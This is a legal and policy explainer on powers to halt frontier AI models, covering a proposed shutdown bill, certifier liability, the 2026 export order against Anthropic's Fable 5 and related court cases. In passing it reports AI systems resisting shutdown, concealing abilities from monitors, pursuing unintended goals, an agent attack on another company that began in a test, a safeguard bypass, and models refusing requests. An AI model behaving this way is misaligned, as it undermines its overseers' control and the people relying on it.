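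The Secretary would have to require covered companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. A company would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
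- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm. Read literally, the fourth could cover ordinary malfunctions, since software often pursues the wrong goal in some small way. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary may order only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

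These events don't count if they happen during red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing. The bill doesn't explain this exception, but it probably exists because developers would test less if provoking deception or sabotage in a test could lead to a shutdown order.

The exclusion has a serious weakness, though, because the Hugging Face attack began in a test. OpenAI could argue that its agents were engaged in structured testing throughout. The government could reply that an attack on another company's live systems takes place outside the test. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which helps the government, but it does not define "other structured testing". Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a system affects anything outside the test environment would fix this.

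The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident "has occurred". But the Commission can act on a well-founded concern about the future. If one of the three named offices is vacant, the validity of the Secretary's order could be in doubt. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance, on site if necessary.

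The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order remains in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft does not set a standard of review or prevent the court from granting a stay.

To investigate, the Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could impose penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would reach the equivalent of the EU's 3% maximum in 75 days. The Secretary could also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to order compliance. Minor violations would not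 count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovery.

### What a private certifier can do

A private certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate, and it can publish its findings if its contract or a law permits. It can demand other things from a developer only if its contract or a statute gives it the right to. An Illinois statute, for example, gives auditors a right to a developer's materials.

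Even where the law supports a certifier, its only sanction is often to refuse a certificate. The AI Act requires a provider that needs a notified body's certificate to let the body into the premises where it designs and tests the system. If the provider denies access, the body can refuse the certificate, but it cannot call the police or impose a fine. If a certified system later stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. If it withdraws the certificate, public authorities have to enforce the resulting ban on sales.

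Withdrawing a certificate has much less effect when no law requires one. Customers may leave or an insurer may raise its premiums, but the developer can keep the model on the market and look for a more agreeable certifier. A published report can do more damage, so developers often want contracts that let them control publication. An evaluator that breaks such a contract risks a lawsuit, and one that publishes false statements may also face a defamation claim.

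### When a certifier gets it wrong

The leading European cases on certifiers' liability concern breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP's implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and visited the company repeatedly without detecting the fraud.

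Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the company would have found the fraud by inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical-device rules of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But once a body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job properly. The Court held that national law governed when a patient could recover damages.

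Schmitt lost her case in Germany a few months later because TÜV Rheinland had received no such warning. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in another PIP case that a notified body could be liable to patients it had no contract with, and sent the case back for a decision on the facts. French courts reached conflicting decisions before the Paris court of appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and owed compensation to some of the women. The EU has since tightened its medical-device law, which now requires surprise audits.

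An AI certifier faces a similar risk if a developer submits one version of a model for testing and releases another. Under the approach in *Schmitt*, the certifier might escape liability if nothing looked wrong. It would be much more likely to be liable if it issued the certificate after seeing test results that did not match the released model. Nobody has yet settled what a competent AI evaluator should check, which makes negligence harder to prove.

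Certifiers have also claimed the immunity that protects states from foreign courts. In 2006 the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. The Italian company RINA had inspected and certified the ship on behalf of Panama, whose flag it flew. When survivors and victims' relatives sued RINA in Genoa, the company argued that it had exercised Panama's sovereign powers and shared Panama's immunity.

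In *LG v Rina* (2020), the Court of Justice held that immunity did not prevent an Italian court from hearing the case if RINA had not used public powers, and its reasoning strongly suggested that RINA had not. RINA worked for a fee under a commercial contract with the shipowner and checked the ship against requirements that others had set. If it withdrew a certificate, the ship could no longer sail, but only because the law imposed that consequence.

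The facts that protect a notified body from challenge under the EU's limits on delegation therefore also weaken any claim to immunity it makes when an injured person sues. The ruling concerned only jurisdiction, so the claimants still had to prove that RINA was at fault.

### When an official gets it wrong

Public bodies are usually harder to sue for damages. A developer harmed by a Commission decision has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, and that the breach caused its loss. In 2017 the General Court annulled the Commission's decision to block UPS from buying its rival TNT, because the Commission had not shown UPS the final version of an economic model it relied on. UPS then claimed about €1.7 billion, and in 2022 the same court rejected the claim because UPS had not proved that the error caused its losses. A developer could likewise get a halt order annulled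 but receive no compensation for lost sales.

In the United States, the federal government is generally immune from damages claims over officials' policy judgments, but it can be liable when they ignore a specific legal duty. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they claimed an agency had licensed it without first receiving legally required test data. H.R. 9917 would not change these rules. It offers no compensation for a mistaken shutdown and does not expressly protect developers from customers who sue them for obeying an order.

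The table compares the powers over models. The entries for private certifiers assume that no special statute applies.

| Point | European Commission | Homeland Security Secretary under H.R. 9917 (proposed) | Private certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Binding requests under Article 91 | Subpoenas for documents and testimony; incident reports within 15 days | What the contract allows |
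| Entry and testing | Can test models, with access to code and weights; no entry power in the model rules | On-site checks that a company has obeyed an order | What the contract allows |
| Power to stop | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Can order proportionate action, including shutdown, after a covered incident | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day under the emergency provisions | None, apart from contractual remedies |
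| Liability or immunity | Damages only for a sufficiently serious breach that caused the loss | General federal immunity, with exceptions | Can be liable to clients and sometimes to injured outsiders; immunity unlikely |
| Review by courts | General Court, then Court of Justice; no automatic stay | Federal appeals court in Washington; no automatic stay | Ordinary lawsuits over contract, negligence or defamation |

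## Testing a halt order against the law it cites: the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department had no general power to halt frontier models, but in June 2026 it used export law to much the same effect. Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a regulation and a statute, so a reader can compare his order with what each provision allows. Four things need checking: whether the law covers the model, whether it covers what Anthropic was doing with the model, whether the provision addresses the danger that worried officials, and whether they followed the right procedure.

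### From launch to restoration

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version, while Mythos 5 lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards and went to a smaller group, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. The Commerce Department's licence demand of 12 June covered both.

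Anthropic shut both models down worldwide because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. Under the export regulations, everyone except US citizens and lawful permanent residents counts as foreign. Internet addresses could not settle who needed a licence because they show only roughly where a user is, and a French engineer working in Ohio needed one while an American on holiday in Paris did not. Business customers made the problem harder because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, the controls could also reach indirect use, where a customer's software or AI agent sends prompts for employees whom Anthropic never deals with. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

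Commerce lifted the controls in stages. After Anthropic addressed the government's concerns, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a limited return of Mythos, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), published on 27 June. Three days later the department ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic could then restore both models without a licence.

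### "Is informed" letters

The June order was an "is informed" letter, a private written notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a specified kind of export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, administers these letters. American agencies normally publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments, but an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without that step.

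*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used this kind of letter to block sales of advanced chips to China. Such letters usually concern specific customers, and broader public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security. The June letter named two models, but it prohibited supplying them to almost everyone outside the United States and millions of people inside it. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

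### Whether the law covers the model

The regulation that Lutnick cited, section 744.22, controls exports according to how the recipient might use them, so it can apply to an item on no control list, provided the export regulations cover that item. They cover software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use something. A model's weights fit these categories best. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

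The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. That left Commerce without a published classification to apply to these models, though it could still issue a letter under section 744.22.

Anthropic might have argued that the regulations did not cover Fable 5, because they exempt widely disseminated software. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible. But Anthropic had sold access to the model and kept the weights, so the exemption would be a much better fit for an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

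A model with unusual hacking ability could also meet the requirement in section 4817(b)(1) of the statute that the technology be emerging and essential to national security. The government therefore had a good case on this first point.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States and releasing them to a foreign national, wherever that person was. Export law calls such a release within the United States a "deemed export". For example, if an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China.

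Neither kind obviously describes what happens when someone uses Fable 5. The user sends a prompt and gets text back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Harvard essay gives three reasons to think that this is not a release:

- In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
- BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and a Fable user, like a cloud customer, never sees the source code or the model's design.
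- The definition of a deemed export covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. Skilled people can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, and the regulations exclude it anyway.

The third reason matters because Commerce would most likely reply that access to a model gives away the technology inside it. Outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But distillation, like reverse engineering, is slow and imperfect, and the object-code rule suggests that a chance of laborious copying is not enough to count as giving the technology away.

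Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make. "Technology" includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. Anthropic plainly releases its models' answers to users, so this theory avoids the dispute over what counts as a release. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they would help to make. The theory would support a rule against certain kinds of answer better than a ban on foreigners asking the models anything, which covers even harmless requests such as help with a cover letter.

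In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use. The inference is reasonable, although legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal framework "facially plausible". He had no obvious bias towards the government, since he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. But he published his analysis on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to rely on Anthropic's description of it. His view is also closer to the Harvard essay's than it first appears. He thought export law could control some aspects of a frontier model, and he too found it "far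 from clear" that remote use was an export.

A court might have upheld the licence requirement for sending the weights abroad or showing them to foreign staff, but set it aside for ordinary users. Anthropic could then have kept both models on sale. Even this narrower order could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, as Rozenshtein points out.

### The reason for the order

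Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter applied equally to users from Britain and Japan, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce's best answer is that a hostile agency can open an account in a friendly country, so a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade. This is a fair argument for strict identity checks but a weaker one for shutting out every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and it does not appear in the letter.

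The public explanations mostly concerned a different danger, a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the bypass, and officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and the export order was a reluctant last resort. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

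Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and argued that other companies' public models could do the same things without a bypass. The company added that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a method that worked broadly. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models, since no developer could yet prevent every bypass.

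A third account would fit section 744.22 much better. Press reports suggested that officials were also worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the concern with the company. If the report was true, Commerce had a reason that matched its regulation but left that reason out of the letter.

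Hoefer also explains why the two sides failed to address each other's arguments. Anthropic assumed that the government should restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Officials may instead have thought that a dangerous ability justifies restriction even if other tools already provide it. The second approach is easier to administer and allows action before a new ability spreads and can no longer be taken back. But almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so the approach could justify controls on almost all of them. Section 744.22 does not clearly adopt either view, and Commerce had not published a standard of its own.

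Section 4817 is not limited to military intelligence, so the statute avoids the problem of the listed countries. It may be the stronger basis for a worldwide order, but it raises a procedural problem.

### Whether Commerce followed the procedure

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that officials had not put the letter through a review by other departments and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval.

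That answer works for the regulation but leaves a question about the statute. Section 4817 also sets up an interagency process, with a period for public comment, to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and subsection (b)(1) gives Commerce power to control only the technologies identified through that process. A challenger would ask when the process had ever identified frontier models. Commerce might reply that the statute allows interim controls so that it can act before a full rule is ready, but that doesn't explain how it could skip the identification.

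Kessler was also vague about the evidence. When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and spoke in general terms of the government's "independent assessments". If the Center examined this bypass before 12 June, its report would be the most important document in any lawsuit, but the government has not published one.

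The Harvard essay considers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury has used to restrict some cloud services to Russia, as an alternative basis for the order. That law covers services more clearly than the export regulations do. But it bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. American courts also normally judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so Commerce could not easily have switched statutes after being sued.

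On the published evidence, the order was probably valid for the weights and too broad for ordinary use.

### The lawsuit by Legion

A customer brought the only reported lawsuit against the order. Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a "contractual right and license" to use it. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

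In *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, Legion mainly argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. This choice reflects an unusual feature of the Act, which exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore generally has to show that Commerce acted outside its powers or breached the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that it reasoned badly. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which the emergency-powers law protects.

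Another difficulty for Legion was that the letter was not addressed to it. An American company with American staff needed no licence to use Fable 5. The government could have argued that Legion lost the model because Anthropic chose to switch it off for everybody. Legion would have answered that the shutdown was the predictable result of the order, since Anthropic had no other practical way to comply. Courts have accepted similar arguments where the government's action left a third party with little choice.

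Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave Legion the main thing it wanted. No ruling on Legion's claims has been reported. A court can still decide such a case if the government might repeat what it did, but judges often decline when the order is no longer in force and nobody is asking for damages. Another developer that receives the same letter would therefore have no judgment on its legality to rely on.

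### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress began questioning Commerce before Legion sued. In a letter dated 18 June, House members wrote that the department appeared to have made a "significant new application" of export law, with consequences for the whole American AI industry (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal criticised ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to all of them. A Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier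 models.

Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward for voluntary testing if it did not want to. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the President's June executive order.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce letter and while Fable 5 was still off the market, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could release the models broadly.

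Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing, because the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. Congress never authorised such a system. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, worries most about favouritism. It imagines one political party getting early access to a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" while the other party does not. But it accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and it asks Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is an early attempt to create such a power.

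The reply begins with the June executive order, which disclaims any licensing requirement. A licence lifts a legal ban, and no law banned the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI could have refused the request without breaking any rule. It also had its own reasons to agree. It sells to the government, agreeing protected it from blame if an attack followed a hurried launch, and the limited preview lasted less than two weeks.

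But a request from an agency that has just shut down a competitor's best product is hard to refuse, and Kessler's evidence suggests that BIS wanted laboratories to notice the shutdown. OpenAI never said that it feared an export order, but there is strong reason to infer that it did.

The legal difference still matters in practice. A real licensing law would require the developer to prove that its model met the standard, whereas a developer that now refuses a government request may release its model unless the government finds a valid power to stop it. The weaknesses in the Fable order give a developer some bargaining strength. But a company that agrees to a request receives no order to challenge in court. The next developer also learns from each informal settlement what officials expect, and Hoefer warns that such decisions can build up into a system of rules that nobody has debated.

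### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

The June order is separate from an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, though some accounts confuse the two. The earlier dispute concerned a different power, the government's control over what it and its contractors buy, which the government could not use to take Claude away from the public. But the dispute led to full court judgments, which show how much can depend on the exact statute an official cites.

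The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

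Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The formal decisions followed on 3 March under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Neither statute was a basis for the June export letter.

A contractor that relied on Hegseth's public announcement would have cut off far more than the designation required. In the California case, the Justice Department conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

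Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the results conflict.

| Point | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Motive that the court found | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
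| Skipped procedure | Enough to matter | Harmless |
| Result | Unlawful; permanent injunction | Upheld by two votes to one |

The California court provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a hearing before the designation. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

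The government's own conduct did much to weaken its case. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to explain. They had first claimed that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, then backed away when it became clear that the company could not. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before treating it as a danger. After announcing the ban, the department kept negotiating a contract and told the company "we are very close here".

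The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference with military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation.

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will compromise a system, whereas section 4713 covers the risk that any person will. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling and did not reject it. On the majority's reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department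 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at another agency, and accepted the department's fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that section 4713 also required malicious intent.

Wording is only part of the explanation, because the two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, despite looking at much the same events. The California court's finding seems better supported, because the officials' public attacks on Anthropic and their continued negotiations are hard to reconcile with a real fear of the product. The majority in Washington had a point that a customer may reasonably refuse a supplier whose terms limit how it can use the goods. The California judge agreed but objected to the penalties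 that went beyond choosing another supplier.

The section 4713 designation remained in force after the September ruling, so defence contractors still had to follow instructions to remove Anthropic's products (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision has been reported yet.

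The outcome could affect the next export order against a model. Legion sued in a court that must follow the Washington appeals court's decisions. According to Steptoe, the September majority held that judges should resolve ambiguity in section 4713 in the government's favour because national security is at stake. Commerce would ask judges to read "release" in its favour for the same reason, and the word is vague enough for that argument to succeed. The list of countries in section 744.22 is clear, so deference would give less support for applying the order to users from Britain or Japan.

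## Checking who may sign: vacancies, removals and disputed succession

The June letter to Anthropic was signed by the right person, whatever its weaknesses. Howard Lutnick signed it as Commerce Secretary, and the Senate had confirmed him in February 2025. Many federal orders come from people with a weaker claim to their office, either deputies filling in during a vacancy or successors to officials whose dismissal by the President is in dispute. A court may set aside such an order without considering whether the AI model was dangerous.

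A recipient should first check who appointed the signer. If the signer is an acting official, the recipient should then check whether that person is eligible to serve and still within the time limit. If a board made the decision, the recipient should check that it had enough members to act. The last check is whether the previous officeholder left lawfully.

### Appointment

The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution sorts federal officials into three groups. The President nominates principal officers, such as department heads, and the Senate confirms them. Inferior officers work under a Senate-confirmed superior, and Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint them. Everyone else is an employee, whom an agency can hire in the ordinary way.

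The Supreme Court applied this to in-house judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018). One of these judges, chosen by SEC staff, had found that the investment adviser Raymond Lucia misled clients about a retirement strategy. The judge fined him $300,000 and barred him from the industry. The Court held that the judges were officers, because they held continuing posts and exercised significant authority, so the commissioners should have appointed them. Lucia had raised the point while the SEC was still considering his case, and he won a new hearing before a different judge.

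An official with a permanent post and the power to order a model off the market would almost certainly be an officer. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Senate-confirmed official must be able to review the final decisions of patent judges, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. The head of the federal testing centre at Commerce does not need Senate confirmation, so Congress could let that person issue halt orders only if a Senate-confirmed superior could reverse them. An outside evaluator who only tests and reports does not need to be appointed as an officer.

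### Acting officials

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs most Senate-confirmed posts in the executive branch. When the holder dies, resigns or cannot do the job, three kinds of people may act:

- the first assistant, usually the deputy, who takes over automatically;
- someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, if the President chooses that person instead;
- a senior employee of the same agency, again if the President chooses, who worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

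An acting official may normally serve for 210 days from the date of the vacancy, or 300 days if the post was vacant around a new President's inauguration. An acting official may also serve while the Senate considers a nominee, and several appeals courts have held that this applies even if the 210 days had already run out. If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, another 210 days begin. Someone who has been acting for 18 months may therefore be serving lawfully, so a recipient needs the Senate's record of nominations as well as the date of the vacancy.

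When the time runs out, the office is vacant. If someone serving outside the Act then performs a "function or duty" of the office, that action has "no force or effect", and nobody may ratify it (approve it afterwards so that it counts from the start). Few American statutes void official actions so plainly. But the Act defines a function or duty as one that a statute or regulation gives to that officer and to no one else. Most federal powers do not qualify, because department heads can usually delegate them. Where a duty belongs to one office alone, the head of the agency may still perform it.

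A court can set aside an acting official's act even when the Vacancies Act's "no force or effect" clause does not cover it. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the Act required Lafe Solomon to stop serving as acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board once President Obama nominated him to the permanent post. The clause exempts that office, so Solomon's complaint against an ambulance company was voidable rather than void. The company had objected in time, and it won.

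### Boards without a quorum

The Vacancies Act does not cover the members of most independent commissions, so an empty seat stays empty until a new member is properly appointed. That can leave a commission without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act.

The National Labor Relations Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In late 2007, with terms about to expire, it delegated its powers to a group of three members. One of them soon left, and the other two decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the group could use the Board's powers only while it had three members.

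In January 2012 President Obama appointed three new members to the National Labor Relations Board without a Senate vote, using his constitutional power to fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess. But the Senate was meeting briefly every few days. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) that a three-day break was too short to count as a recess. So the Board had lacked a quorum when it ruled against Noel Canning, a soft-drink bottler, even though it had five sitting members.

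The comparable question for the European Commission is whether the commissioners adopted the decision together or empowered a colleague or senior official to take it. In *Commission v BASF* (1994), plastics producers challenged fines for price-fixing. The Court of Justice annulled the decision because nobody had authenticated its final text as the Commission's rules required. It rejected a lower court's ruling that the decision was legally non-existent, so even a serious defect like this normally leaves an EU decision in force until judges annul it.

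### Two acting directors at the consumer bureau

Congress sometimes writes a separate succession rule for one agency, and the rule may conflict with the Vacancies Act. On 24 November 2017 Richard Cordray resigned as director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, and made his chief of staff, Leandra English, deputy director. Under the law that created the Bureau, the deputy serves as acting director in the director's "absence or unavailability". President Trump used the Vacancies Act the same day to name his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, acting director. English sued over the weekend, and on Monday she and Mulvaney each wrote to the staff as acting director.

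English argued in *English v. Trump* that the Bureau's own rule was newer and more specific, and that Congress had wanted the Bureau to be independent of the White House, where Mulvaney still worked. The government replied that a resignation differs from an absence and that, in any case, nothing in the Bureau's law took away the President's other option. Within days, Judge Timothy Kelly refused to grant English an order, and he refused again in January 2018, because he thought both laws applied and the President could choose between them. English dropped her appeal that July, after Trump had nominated a permanent director, so no appeals court settled the question. Mulvaney had been in control from the first morning anyway, and the Bureau's general counsel had advised the staff to follow him.

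### The broken line at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security's trouble began with an error in a succession list. The department had one list for when a Secretary resigned and another for when a disaster left the Secretary unable to act. When Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen resigned in April 2019, she changed only the disaster list. Kevin McAleenan, the head of border protection, took over, although the resignation list put Christopher Krebs, the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, ahead of him. In November, McAleenan changed the succession order to put Chad Wolf next, then left.

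The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in August 2020 that McAleenan had never lawfully been acting Secretary, so he could not change the succession order and Wolf had no valid claim to the post either. The department answered that Nielsen had plainly meant McAleenan to succeed her. Several courts relied instead on the text she had signed. A judge in California blocked Wolf's increase in immigration fees, and another in New York set aside his restrictions on DACA, a programme that protects from deportation people who came to the country as children. Wolf resigned in January 2021 and blamed the rulings.

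Courts then disagreed about whether a later Secretary could validate these rules by ratifying them. The next Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had Senate confirmation and ratified some of the rules issued under Wolf. In *AsylumWorks v. Mayorkas* (2022), a judge in Washington, D.C., held that his ratification did not validate a rule on asylum seekers' work permits. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld his ratification of a rule on immigration bonds because the power to make that rule did not belong to the Secretary alone.

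An acting official's authority depends on an unbroken line of succession from the last Senate-confirmed holder of the office, so it isn't enough to check that the previous official named them as successor.

### The interim US attorneys

US attorneys are the chief federal prosecutors in their districts. The Attorney General can appoint an interim US attorney for 120 days, after which the district's judges may choose someone to serve until the vacancy is filled, as Lawfare explains. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to keep its own choices in office longer. It named them first assistants after the posts had become vacant, and said the Vacancies Act made them acting US attorneys.

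John Sarcone took charge of the federal prosecutor's office in Albany, New York, and issued subpoenas to Letitia James, the state's attorney general. In August 2026 the Second Circuit appeals court ruled two to one that he was unlawfully appointed, because only a first assistant already in place when the vacancy arises can take over, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*. The Ninth Circuit had ruled the same way that week on Sigal Chattah in Nevada. KQ2 counts Sarcone's as the third such appeals court defeat, after a December 2025 ruling on Alina Habba in New Jersey.

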